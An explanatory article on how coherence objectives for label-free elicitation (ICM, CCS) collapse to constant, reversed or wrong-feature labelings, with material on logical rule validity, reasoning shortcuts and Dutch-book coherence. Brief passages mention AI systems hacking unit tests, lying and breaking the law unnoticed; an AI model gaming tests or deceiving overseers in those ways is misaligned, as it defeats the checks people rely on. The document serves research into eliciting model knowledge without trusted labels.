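# Degenerate and trivial solutions to coherence objectives

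## Labeling data without ground truth, and how it can succeed at nothing

A coherence objective scores a set of answers only on how well they fit together, without comparing them to the truth. Researchers use such objectives to label data when they have no labels they trust. A program searches through possible sets of answers and keeps the one that scores best, which the researchers then use as if an expert had written it. An old weakness of this approach is that some sets of answers fit together perfectly but contain no information. For example, if every item in a dataset is labeled "true", each label is easy to predict from the others even though all of them are worthless.

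A labeling assigns one label, usually true or false, to every item in a dataset. A degenerate solution is one that scores well on the objective but carries no information about the items. Collapse occurs when a search or training run arrives at a degenerate solution.

### Why anyone works without labels

People normally teach a language model a task by labeling examples or rating the model's answers. This works as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) describes what happens when they can't. A model trained to imitate human text picks up common misconceptions, and a model rewarded for answers people rate highly may produce errors the raters miss. Making the model more capable does not fix this, because the problem is the training target.

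*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) includes one such case, in which the task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and pick the man's. Five annotators, all native speakers with long experience of reading and writing, reached 60% accuracy on the test questions and 53.8% on the training examples, where chance is 50%. A language model given correct labels as examples reached about 80%. So did internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for labels that predict one another and used no correct labels. The search may have contributed less than these figures suggest, since simply asking the model gave about 75% on the same data in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues). Although the annotators' labels were close to chance in accuracy, they were perfectly consistent,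 never marking post A as the man's in one comparison and post B as the man's in its mirror image.

In other cases, nobody can write an answer key, even for a test. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways humans would not notice. If a labeling method fails at such a task, the failure may go unnoticed.

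When no person supplies the answers, most work on language models gets the information from a base model, which developers have trained to predict text but have not trained further on demonstrations, ratings or rewards. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the sum of the log probabilities that such a model gives to each answer, given the answers before it. A high sum means that the answers are jointly likely according to the base model. "Without supervision" therefore means without labels for the task at hand, and the method can be no better than what the base model learned from its training text. Other methods ignore the model's output and train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it processes a text.

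### Four claims, sixteen labelings

Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with a dataset of four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small automatic checks on a program. To hack them is to make them pass without writing code that does the job.)

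Each of the four claims can be true or false, so there are 16 possible labelings. Most are inconsistent, because claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, as do claims 3 and 4. A logical constraint is a rule about which combinations of labels are allowed on related items. Here, the two claims in each pair must have opposite labels. Labeling one claim in a pair therefore determines the label of the other, which leaves four labelings.

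| Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | More harmless, on this labeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | True | False | True | honesty; correct code |
| True | False | True | False | lying; hacked tests |
| False | True | True | False | honesty; hacked tests |
| True | False | False | True | lying; correct code |

The constraint can't rule out any more labelings because it doesn't specify how one pair relates to the other. The objective must also require all the labels to follow one concept, so that anyone who had three of them could work out the fourth. ICM tests this by putting the other claims and their labels into the base model's prompt and taking the probability of the remaining label. If honesty is marked as more harmless than lying, a base model that has learned the ordinary concept of harmlessness will give a high probability to "True" for correct code. The two labelings that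 combine honesty with hacked tests, or lying with correct code, score badly, which leaves the correct labeling and its exact reverse.

Fit alone cannot distinguish a labeling from its reverse. The reversed labeling also follows a single concept, harmfulness, and its labels predict one another just as well. Exchanging true and false everywhere leaves the score unchanged, a property called flip symmetry. Deciding which side of the split means "true" is called orientation, and the grounds for that decision must come from outside the objective.

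Wen and colleagues say that the base model breaks the tie in the example, because it gives a higher probability to "True" for both claims 2 and 4 than to "False" for both. The ICM score therefore measures more than fit. The base model computes it from English words, and "harmless" and "True" keep the meanings they had in the training text. In a comment on the researchers' forum post, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, someone replicating the work gave part of the credit to such "semantic anchors", words like "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. That is one person's impression and not a controlled test, but it agrees with the researchers' remark in the post that people still have to specify the task. The other way to break the tie is to give one or more items a trusted ground-truth label, called an anchor label, and one is enough in this example.

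The step from four labelings to two also assumes that harmlessness is more salient to the base model than alphabetical order, where salience means how prominent a feature is in a model's representation of the data. The third row of the table marks claims 2 and 3 as true, and these are the only claims in which the first-named option comes earlier in the alphabet ("honesty" before "lying", "hacking" before "writing"). This labeling therefore also follows a single concept, and logic gives no reason to prefer harmlessness to alphabetical order.

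Wen and colleagues built a test to show what happens without salience. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", always counted that poem as the better one, and asked which poem was better. The intended labels followed a simple rule, but a base model has no reason to connect that rule with the quality of poems, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

### Four failures

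The simplest failure is a constant labeling, which gives every item the same label. Labeling all four claims "True" gets half of them right but doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Mutual prediction on its own favors this labeling, because a fourth "True" is easy to predict from the other three. The rule of opposite labels excludes it, but that rule matters more on some datasets than on others. When Wen and colleagues removed the logical constraints, the search almost always gave every item the same label on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot answers to rank by helpfulness and harmlessness. This rarely happened on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

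The wording of the rule also matters. If it forbids contradictory claims from both being true but does not require one of them to be true, nine of the sixteen labelings satisfy it, including the one that marks every claim "False". High accuracy does not prove that a labeling is informative either. In one test by Canavan and colleagues, 99% of the command sequences in the training data were safe and the rest were malicious. Labeling every sequence in that set "safe" would be 99% accurate but would catch no attacks.

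Methods that produce probabilities instead of labels have their own trivial solution, which is to give every claim a probability of one half. The probabilities of claims 1 and 2 then add up to one, as those of contradictory claims should, and so do those of claims 3 and 4. This satisfies the probabilistic form of the rule that excluded the constant labeling, but the reader still doesn't learn which claims are true. Burns and colleagues noted this solution in their own method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give opposite answers to a question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". They added a second term to the objective that penalizes probabilities near one half.

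Assigning a probability of one half to every statement is a degenerate solution, but one half may be the best estimate for a question that has no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political value statements that have no agreed truth value, and looked for methods that would be confident about the math and uncertain about the political statements. Every label-free method they tried was about as confident on the political statements as on the math.

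A reversed labeling gets all four claims wrong, but it contains the same information as the correct labeling, and one reliable anchor label can fix it. This failure tends to go unnoticed in published evaluations because the orientation is chosen using ground truth. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy for both orientations and reported the higher figure. Canavan and colleagues oriented their fully unsupervised probes by whichever direction gave the better AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true item outscores a randomly chosen false one. The resulting numbers measure how well a probe separates true from false, but not whether a user without labels would have identified which group was true. The stakes are higher for that user than with a constant labeling, because a developer who trained a chatbot on the reversed labels of the four claims would be rewarding it for lies and hacked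 tests.

The last failure is an informative split on the wrong feature, such as the alphabetical labeling above. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the best possible CCS score. They then added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing movie reviews. Label-free methods that had separated positive from negative reviews scored at chance on that task, and many of the probes separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts instead. Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern without adding words. When they asked whether public statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

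Wrong features are a separate research problem, and from here on they come up only where they limit a fix for the other three failures. For example, they limit the use of a single anchor label to orient a labeling. Suppose the search has returned the alphabetical labeling and the anchor is claim 2, which is true. The labeling agrees with the anchor, so the orientation looks settled, but the labeling still mislabels claims 3 and 4.

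### The order of work

Anyone building or judging a label-free method can check for these failures in a fixed order, starting by listing the answers the objective allows. This step requires only the rules, not a model or other data, and it shows whether a loosely worded constraint allows every answer to be "False".

The next step is to block the constant solutions, both constant labels and a constant one half. This has to come before orientation because a constant answer doesn't split the claims into two sides to choose between. An anchor label on claim 2 would only change the labels from all "False" to all "True".

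Once the result is a real split, the user orients it and then tests whether it is stable, usually by repeating the run and changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Orientation comes first because two runs that found the same split in opposite orientations would seem to disagree on every item. Results can vary greatly between seeds. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS probes from 50 seeds in each experiment, and with the planted words a substantial number of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly while others did not. Qiu and colleagues saw occasional collapse and large differences between seeds in early runs of their own search, and suspected that it was settling on answers with high coherence and low accuracy.

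Label accuracy can also fall during a single run. When Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM on Alpaca with the original settings, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labeled all 256 examples. They could see the fall because they had the correct labels, but a user without those labels would not have known when to stop.

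## Working out which labelings a set of logical rules allows

A logical constraint excludes a degenerate solution only if its wording does, and anyone can check the wording before running a search. The check takes each rule on its own and asks three questions:

1. Does the rule allow all the items it covers to be false?
2. Does it allow all of them to be true?
3. If a pattern of labels satisfies the rule, does the reversed pattern always satisfy it too?

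A rule is 0-valid if it allows all-false, 1-valid if it allows all-true, and complementive if, whenever it allows a pattern, it also allows the pattern with every value flipped. These names come from the literature on Schaefer's dichotomy theorem, a result in computational complexity that Thomas Schaefer proved in 1978, where false is written as 0 and true as 1. The theorem separates the kinds of true/false rules for which a computer can quickly find a satisfying assignment from those for which the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to verify. Rule sets in which every rule is 0-valid form one of the six easy classes, and those in which every rule is 1-valid form another. They are easy because a constant answer satisfies every rule. For someone labeling data, this is a problem because the rules can't exclude that constant labeling.

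Listing the patterns a rule allows is enough to answer the questions. "At most one of these two answers is true" allows false-false, true-false and false-true. The rule is 0-valid because it allows all-false, but it isn't 1-valid because it forbids all-true. It isn't complementive either, because reversing false-false gives true-true. True-false and false-true are reversals of each other, but a complementive rule must allow the reversal of every pattern it allows.

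A rule about k items has only 2^k true/false patterns to check. Counting the labelings that satisfy all the rules on a large dataset can be far harder. For rules of the form "exactly one of these three is true", even deciding whether any labeling satisfies them all is NP-complete. Checking each rule separately avoids most of this work because the results combine simply.

### From single rules to a rule set

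A labeling satisfies a set of rules when it satisfies every rule, so a single failure excludes it. The all-false labeling is allowed exactly when every rule is 0-valid (satisfied when all its variables are false), and the all-true labeling exactly when every rule is 1-valid (satisfied when all are true). For example, "at most one of A and B is true" excludes the all-true labeling and "at least one of A and B is true" excludes the all-false labeling, so a set containing both rules allows neither.

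If every rule is complementive, the reverse of any permitted labeling is also permitted, so the rule set has flip symmetry. But a set can also have flip symmetry when some of its rules are not complementive. For example, neither "at most one of two" nor "at least one of two" is complementive, but together they mean "exactly one of two", which is. So when some rule is not complementive, the user still has to check the rules in combination.

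Ruling out constant labelings is a weak guarantee, because a rule constrains only the items it mentions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 claims and the only rule is that two of them must have opposite labels. The rule prohibits labeling every claim "False", but it allows labeling 999 claims "False" and one "True". To be useful, the rules have to cover nearly all the items. For example, if a set of comparisons includes every pair in both orders, requiring opposite labels for the two orders covers every item and forces exactly half of the labels to be "True".

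The check also assumes that the search never breaks a rule, while many methods only penalize violations. Wen and colleagues define the ICM score as α times the sum of the labels' log probabilities, minus the number of inconsistencies, with α starting at 50. The formula counts each inconsistent pair twice, so a labeling that violates every pair rule loses one point per label. With α at 50, an increase of 0.02 in the average log probability offsets this loss. A constant labeling that violated every pair rule would therefore outscore a fully consistent one if it raised the typical probability of a label from 90% to 92%. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many inconsistencies, and added a separate step to repair inconsistent pairs.

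Some objectives have flip symmetry without explicit rules. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) represents claims as points in a graph and gives each link a weight between -1 (the claims conflict) and 1 (they agree). The program divides the claims into an accepted and a rejected set, and the coherence of the division is minus the sum of the weights on the links between the sets. If a and b both conflict fully with c, putting a and b on one side and c on the other scores 2. The score is the same whichever side the user calls "accepted". Accepting everything or rejecting everything cuts no links and scores 0, so neither is optimal when some division scores above zero.

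### Verdicts on common rules

| Rule | All-false allowed? | All-true allowed? | Reversal always allowed? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation have opposite labels | No | No | Yes | Blocks both constants, leaves orientation open |
| At most one of several answers is true | Yes | No | No | Leaves all-false open |
| Exactly one of two is true | No | No | Yes | Same as opposite labels |
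| Exactly one of three or more is true | No | No | No | Blocks both constants and the reversed labeling |
| Two answers that agree have the same label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Blocks none of the three |
| If A is true, then B is true | Yes | Yes | No | Leaves both constants open |
| "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are | Yes | Yes | No | Leaves both constants open, can help with orientation |
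| Asymmetry: "A beats B" and "B beats A" are not both true | Yes | No | No | Leaves all-false open |
| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | Yes | Yes | No | Leaves both constants open |
| Asymmetry and transitivity, with no ties | No | No | Yes | Blocks both constants, allows the reversed ranking |

"Exactly one of three or more" is the only rule in the table that blocks all three. In a group of four answers, reversing a permitted labeling makes three answers true, which breaks the rule. Users can therefore orient a labeling without an anchor label if they know that each question has exactly one correct answer among three or more. The other rules marked "No" in the reversal column are less dependable. For example, "If A then B" forbids the reversed labeling only if the original contains a case where A is false and B is true.

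Reversing a preference ranking preserves both asymmetry and transitivity, even though neither rule is complementive. With three responses, there are six statements of the form "X beats Y" and 64 ways to label them true or false. Requiring exactly one winner in each pair leaves 8 labelings. Transitivity rules out two of these, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and its reverse. The other 6 are the possible rankings, and exchanging true and false reverses each one. If the rules allow ties, 19 labelings satisfy asymmetry and transitivity, including the one in which no response beats another.

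### What "cannot both be True" rules out

Wen and colleagues word ICM's rules in a way that fits both "at most one" and "exactly one". In the main text, they write that two different answers to a math problem "cannot both be True", and they apply the same wording to the statements that response A beats B and that B beats A. Taken literally, this is an at-most-one rule. It permits three patterns instead of two for each pair in the four-claim example, so nine labelings survive instead of four. The five additional labelings are all-false and the four that mark exactly one claim "True". A search under the literal rule could therefore still collapse to all-false.

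The paper's appendix uses the stricter form, in which the two labels must differ. It infers this from "cannot both be True", but the inference holds only if at least one of the statements is true. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's research blog, calls the two statements "mutually exclusive", which also allows both to be false.

ICM's repair steps also depend on how the rule is read. The standard version finds inconsistent pairs and gives each the best-scoring consistent labels. Under the literal rule, a pair with both statements labeled "False" is consistent, so the program never repairs it. The large-scale version finds the label in each group that the model is most confident about and changes the others to be consistent with it. If that label is "False", the literal rule allows either label for the opposite statement, so only the stricter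 rule determines the result.

Work with the public code and datasets shows that the rules differ between tasks. Shrivastava and colleagues reran ICM from the official repository and built simpler methods on the same datasets. For Alpaca, which contains paired chatbot answers, their methods apply the strict rule by marking the more probable of two opposite statements true and the other false. This agrees with the appendix but isn't direct evidence of what the original runs enforced. An independent reimplementation by ericflo (2025), *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) Implementation*, keeps the loose wording for preferences ("if A>B then B cannot be >A"). That wording allows both statements to be false, so anyone reusing the code would need to check how it treats such pairs.

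For GSM8K, a set of school math problems with several proposed solutions each, Shrivastava and colleagues allow at most one numerical answer per problem to be true. If none of a problem's solutions has a model truth score above zero, they mark all of them false. They are right not to require a true answer, because every proposed solution may be wrong, and the search would then have to label a wrong answer true. As a result, labeling every solution false satisfies all the logical rules on this dataset, and the user needs another way to block that labeling.

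A rule can also be too strict and exclude the correct labeling. Shrivastava and colleagues require the same label for all GSM8K solutions with the same numerical answer, but Wen and colleagues' ground truth also depends on the intermediate steps. A solution that reaches the right number through a wrong step is incorrect by that standard, yet the rule gives it the same label as a fully correct solution. Before adding a stricter rule to block a constant labeling, the user has to check whether the rule holds for the data.

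TruthfulQA is an exception because, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replaced the stated rule with one based on the ground-truth labels. Answers to the same question had to receive the same predicted label if their true labels matched, and different ones if they didn't. This leaves only two labelings per question, one the reverse of the other, so recognizing one obviously false answer determines the labels of the rest. Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of four answers naming London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. All four have the ground-truth label "False", so the rule only permits marking them all true or all false. Since the answers contradict one another, a language model will assign the all-true version a lower probability. The rule therefore leaks ground truth into a method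 that is supposed to work without it, which makes ICM's results on this dataset with the constraint hard to interpret.

### Obeying "if A then B" by denying A

An implication is true whenever its condition is false. A learner can therefore obey "if A then B" on every item by never accepting A, and it then learns nothing about B. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, measured the problem on images of handwritten digits. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training data but kept those for the other nine digits. They replaced the missing labels with a rule that if an image looks like a 9 after a rotation of 180 degrees, it is a 6. The intended solution is to recognize the rotated 9 and conclude that the original is a 6, but it is easier to satisfy the rule by no longer classifying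 rotated images as 9s.

All five existing methods tested reached the easier solution. A network trained with Semantic Loss, which rewards the probability given to outputs that satisfy a rule, satisfied the rule on 97.0% of the 6s but identified none of them as a 6. Its overall accuracy was 85.5%, lower than the 89.4% of a network trained without the rule. About one test digit in ten is a 6, so 89.4% is close to the best possible accuracy for a network that never answers "6".

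Li and colleagues rewrote the rule as "the rotated image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and gave each half a weight. The network learns separate weights for different inputs during training, so the loss depends on how an image satisfies the rule as well as whether it does. Their method satisfied the rule on 98.9% of the 6s, about the same as Semantic Loss, but correctly answered "6" on 97.7% of them, and its overall accuracy rose to 98.8%. The advantage shrank on USPS, another handwritten-digit dataset, which the networks had not trained on. The method answered "6" on 75.2% of the 6s there, while the older methods still never did.

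The total satisfaction rate doesn't distinguish between these methods, so a user should report separately how often the condition was false and how often the conclusion was true. A user can check without ground truth whether a labeling ever marks A true, and if it never does, the rule has had no effect on B. Ground truth is needed only to determine whether A should have been true.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, return to the missing 6s and point out that a network which suppresses every 9 receives no training signal about what a 6 looks like. Many methods also let a network satisfy a rule through partial truth values, without committing to an answer. Their method instead matches each output of the network to one logical statement, so that a broken rule produces a correction to the prediction responsible.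 In their experiments on variants of the digit data, this reduced vacuous solutions significantly compared with methods based on soft probabilities. It also reduced errors in which the network commits to definite answers that satisfy every rule but mean the wrong thing.

### Reasoning shortcuts

Researchers have studied errors of that kind in neuro-symbolic learning, which combines a neural network with logical rules. The network identifies concepts in an input, such as the digits in two images, and the rules derive a label from the concepts, such as the sum of the digits. Developers usually train the system only on the labels. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of assigning concepts to inputs that fits the training labels as well as possible but does not match the true concepts.

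One example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights makes the right decision every time, because the car must stop for both. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance might ignore pedestrians too.

These systems have more supervision than a label-free method, since someone provides a correct label for every training example. Rules and correct labels together can still leave several solutions, and Marconato and colleagues show how to count them. Let g be the true concepts in an example, let α be a function that turns true concepts into the concepts the network reads, and let β be the function that applies the rules to get a label. The number of solutions that fit the training data perfectly is

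Σ over all α of 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data }

The expression in braces is 1 if the network's reading leads to the correct label on every example, and 0 otherwise. The count includes the correct reading, which *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) subtracts to get the number of shortcuts. The formula covers only readings that always turn the same concepts into the same answer, and it assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. For methods based on probabilistic logic, mixtures of two such solutions also fit perfectly, so there can be infinitely many solutions.

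Takemura and Inoue describe a small dataset called MNIST-Half, which uses only the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. The other two allow it to read 2, 3 and 4 as 2, 3 and 4; as 3, 2 and 3; or as 4, 1 and 2. That makes three solutions, and the last two are shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) provides a program, countrss, that counts the solutions for larger tasks.

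More data does not always help, even when the training data contain every possible input. Marconato and colleagues tested a task in which the label says whether the number of ones among three bits is odd or even. Four of the eight bit patterns are odd and four are even, so a network that reads all three bits together can replace each pattern with any of the four that have the same label. That gives 4^8 = 65,536 solutions that get every label right. If the same small network has to read each bit separately, it has only four options: copy the bit, reverse it, always answer 0 or always answer 1. Only copying gives the right label on all eight patterns. Reversing fails because flipping an odd number of bits turns an odd count of ones into an even count. With two bits, the reversed solution would be allowed, as it is under a complementive rule.

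### How well the remedies worked

Reading concepts separately is a form of disentanglement, meaning that the reading of one concept cannot depend on the others. Marconato and colleagues tested it with three systems: Semantic Loss, DeepProbLog, which derives labels by probabilistic logic, and Logic Tensor Networks, which work with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. They trained models from different seeds until they had 30 that fitted the labels almost perfectly. Without disentanglement, all of these models learned a shortcut on the three-bit task, and between 82.9% and 100% did on a task of adding two digits. With disentanglement, no model from any of the three systems learned a shortcut on either task.

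Those datasets contained every combination of concepts. Disentanglement was not enough on MNIST-EvenOdd, where the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Even and odd digits can exchange meanings there without making any sum wrong. Marconato and colleagues then added three other remedies:

- a reconstruction penalty, which requires the system to rebuild the image from the concepts it has read;
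- an entropy term, which rewards using all possible concepts about equally often;
- correct labels for some of the concepts.

The table gives the F1 score for the digits themselves, a combined measure of precision and recall on which 100 is perfect.

| Remedy added to disentanglement | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
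| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

With no added remedy, the systems scored between 85.1 and 99.3 on the sums, so their task scores gave little sign that they had misread nearly every digit. Reconstruction alone did not help. In theory it prevents a system from reading two different digits as the same one, which would exclude both shortcuts in MNIST-Half, but it cannot exclude a one-to-one exchange of meanings. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already discussed limits of both reconstruction and concept labels. The entropy term did help when combined with concept labels, at least for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. It has a drawback for users who don't know the class balance,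 because it favors equal use of all concepts even when some are rare in the data.

Adding a second task worked better. On another small dataset, the systems had F1 scores for the digits of about zero when they had to predict only the sum of two digits, between 37.6 and 78.1 when they had to predict only the product, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they had to predict both. With both tasks, a reading of the digits had to satisfy two sets of rules, and the shortcuts that worked for addition failed for multiplication. This remedy needs no labels for the concepts, but it needs a second task that depends on the same concepts and has its own correct labels.

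Marconato and colleagues also ran DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a dataset of real driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. The system scored 71.4 on the actions but only 39.4 on the concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, so it had collapsed on the concepts while still choosing actions fairly well. The entropy term raised the concept score to 48.1. Concept labels raised it to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

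Marconato and colleagues doubt that Li and colleagues' approach would solve this problem because, they argue, it spreads probability over all the concepts that satisfy the rules, including the unintended ones. A method can thus prevent a learner from satisfying a rule vacuously and still let it learn the wrong one of the remaining solutions.

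## Probabilities that pass every coherence test and say nothing

When a method gives each item a probability instead of a label, the rules of probability replace the logical constraints and allow more worthless answers. A finite dataset has a finite number of permitted labelings, but any mixture of them satisfies the rules of probability, and some mixtures contain no information about the items.

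### De Finetti's theorem

The standard test treats probabilities as prices. A forecaster who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and to sell the same bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses the forecaster money whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who put the chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election at 60% for both major parties. Bets on both would cost this forecaster $1.20, and at most one could return $1.

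Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is safe from every Dutch book exactly when it is coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes produces all of them. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves an equivalent version that is easier to apply. In this version, each possible truth assignment is a row of ones and zeros, and the coherent probabilities are the weighted averages of these rows, with nonnegative weights that sum to one.

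The claims A, B and "A and B" have four possible combinations of truth values: (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 on these combinations give probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for "A and B", so these probabilities are coherent. If a forecaster raised the last probability to 0.4 and kept the other two, no weights could produce all three. A trader could then sell the forecaster a $1 bet on "A and B" for 40 cents and buy a $1 bet on B from the forecaster for 30 cents. Whenever the first bet pays, the second does too, so the trader gains at least 10 cents.

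*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) explains de Finetti's geometric proof. If the probabilities are a weighted average of truth assignments, the price of any set of bets is the same weighted average of its payoffs. An average cannot exceed every number that goes into it, so in at least one case the bets pay at least what they cost. Incoherent probabilities lie outside the set of these averages, and their differences from the nearest coherent probabilities give the stakes for a Dutch book.

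The theorem does not restrict the weights. Equal weight on all four rows gives probabilities of 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for "A and B". Full weight on (0, 0, 0) is also coherent, even if A and B are both true and the forecast therefore gives probability 0 to three true statements. Every labeling that satisfies the logical rules is likewise a coherent forecast, including any constant labeling the rules permit.

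The result also depends on which truth assignments the tester decides are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses someone who has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth. A probability of one half seems more reasonable for that person than certainty, but if the statement is a logical truth, any probability below one permits a Dutch book. A tester who doesn't know either will count both the statement's truth and its falsity as possible, so a probability of one half will pass.

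### A forecaster that always answers one half

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question passes many coherence tests. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation sum to one. Its probability for "A and B" is no higher than its probability for either claim alone, and its probability for "A or B" is no lower. The identity P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) also holds, since both sides equal one.

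De Finetti's theorem implies that any average of labelings the rules permit is coherent. A labeling and its reverse average to one half on every claim, so the constant one half is coherent if the rules permit both. This holds for every rule set that permits at least one labeling and has flip symmetry, meaning that the reverse of any permitted labeling is also permitted. This is why the consistency term of contrast-consistent search has a solution at 0.5. The constant can also be coherent without flip symmetry. For example, the rule "an even number of these three claims are true" permits four labelings, none of which is the reverse of another, but they still average to one half on every claim.

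This forecaster is incoherent when exactly one of three outcomes must happen, because it gives each a probability of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. It would pay $1.50 for three bets that together return $1. Its conditional probabilities are also inconsistent. P(A and B) should equal P(A) × P(B given A), but the forecaster gives 0.5 for P(A and B), while the product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Paleka and colleagues tested language models on ten checks of this kind. They point out that a forecaster could pass Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence by answering 50% to everything. Going through all ten shows that it passes seven. The last column is for a forecaster that treats A, B and C as independent tosses of a fair coin.

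| Check | Requirement | Always 0.5 | Fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same probability | Passes | Passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Passes | Passes |
| AndOr | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Passes | Passes: 1 = 0.25 + 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | Passes | Passes |
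| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B) and at most their sum | Passes | Passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | Fails: 0.5 against 1 | Passes: 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| Cond | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails: 0.25 against 0.5 | Passes: both 0.25 |
| CondCond | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A, B and C) | Fails: 0.125 against 0.5 | Passes: both 0.125 |
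| ExpEvidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | Passes | Passes |

Paleka and colleagues score each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where prices move as the trader buys, and they count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. The constant forecaster scores about 0.17 on the But check, 0.07 on Cond, 0.19 on CondCond and zero on the rest, an average of about 0.04. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, averaged 0.06, so a user who ranked the two by average consistency would choose the constant forecaster. The model also failed more than half of the Negation checks, which the constant forecaster never fails.

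### Equal weight on every possibility

The fair-coin forecaster gives equal weight to every possible truth assignment. This requires knowing how the questions are related, but nothing about the events themselves. If exactly one of three outcomes must happen, it gives each a probability of one third, so they sum to one. Adding checks does not help, because every valid check follows from the rules of probability, and this forecaster obeys all of them. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues more generally that once a set of answers passes the full test, no further test of the same answers can reject it as incoherent, but warns that the probabilities behind coherent answers could still be arbitrary.

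Richer tests do catch a constant answer, but correcting it can produce another uninformative forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent forecast, there is a coherent one with a better Brier score whatever happens. For the three exclusive outcomes, answering 0.5 each time scores 0.25. Moving to the nearest coherent forecast, a third each, improves the score to 0.22 whichever outcome occurs, but the forecast still doesn't favor any of them.

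The second part of the theorem is that no rival forecast can do at least as well as a coherent one in every possible outcome. This holds for the fair-coin forecaster too. An expert's forecasts may be far better on the outcomes that actually occur, but showing this requires some information about which outcomes those are.

In actual language models, coherence and accuracy tend to go together. Paleka and colleagues found that violations of Cond had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. They attribute part of the relationship to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They had also excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, which is the score of a constant 0.5 forecast.

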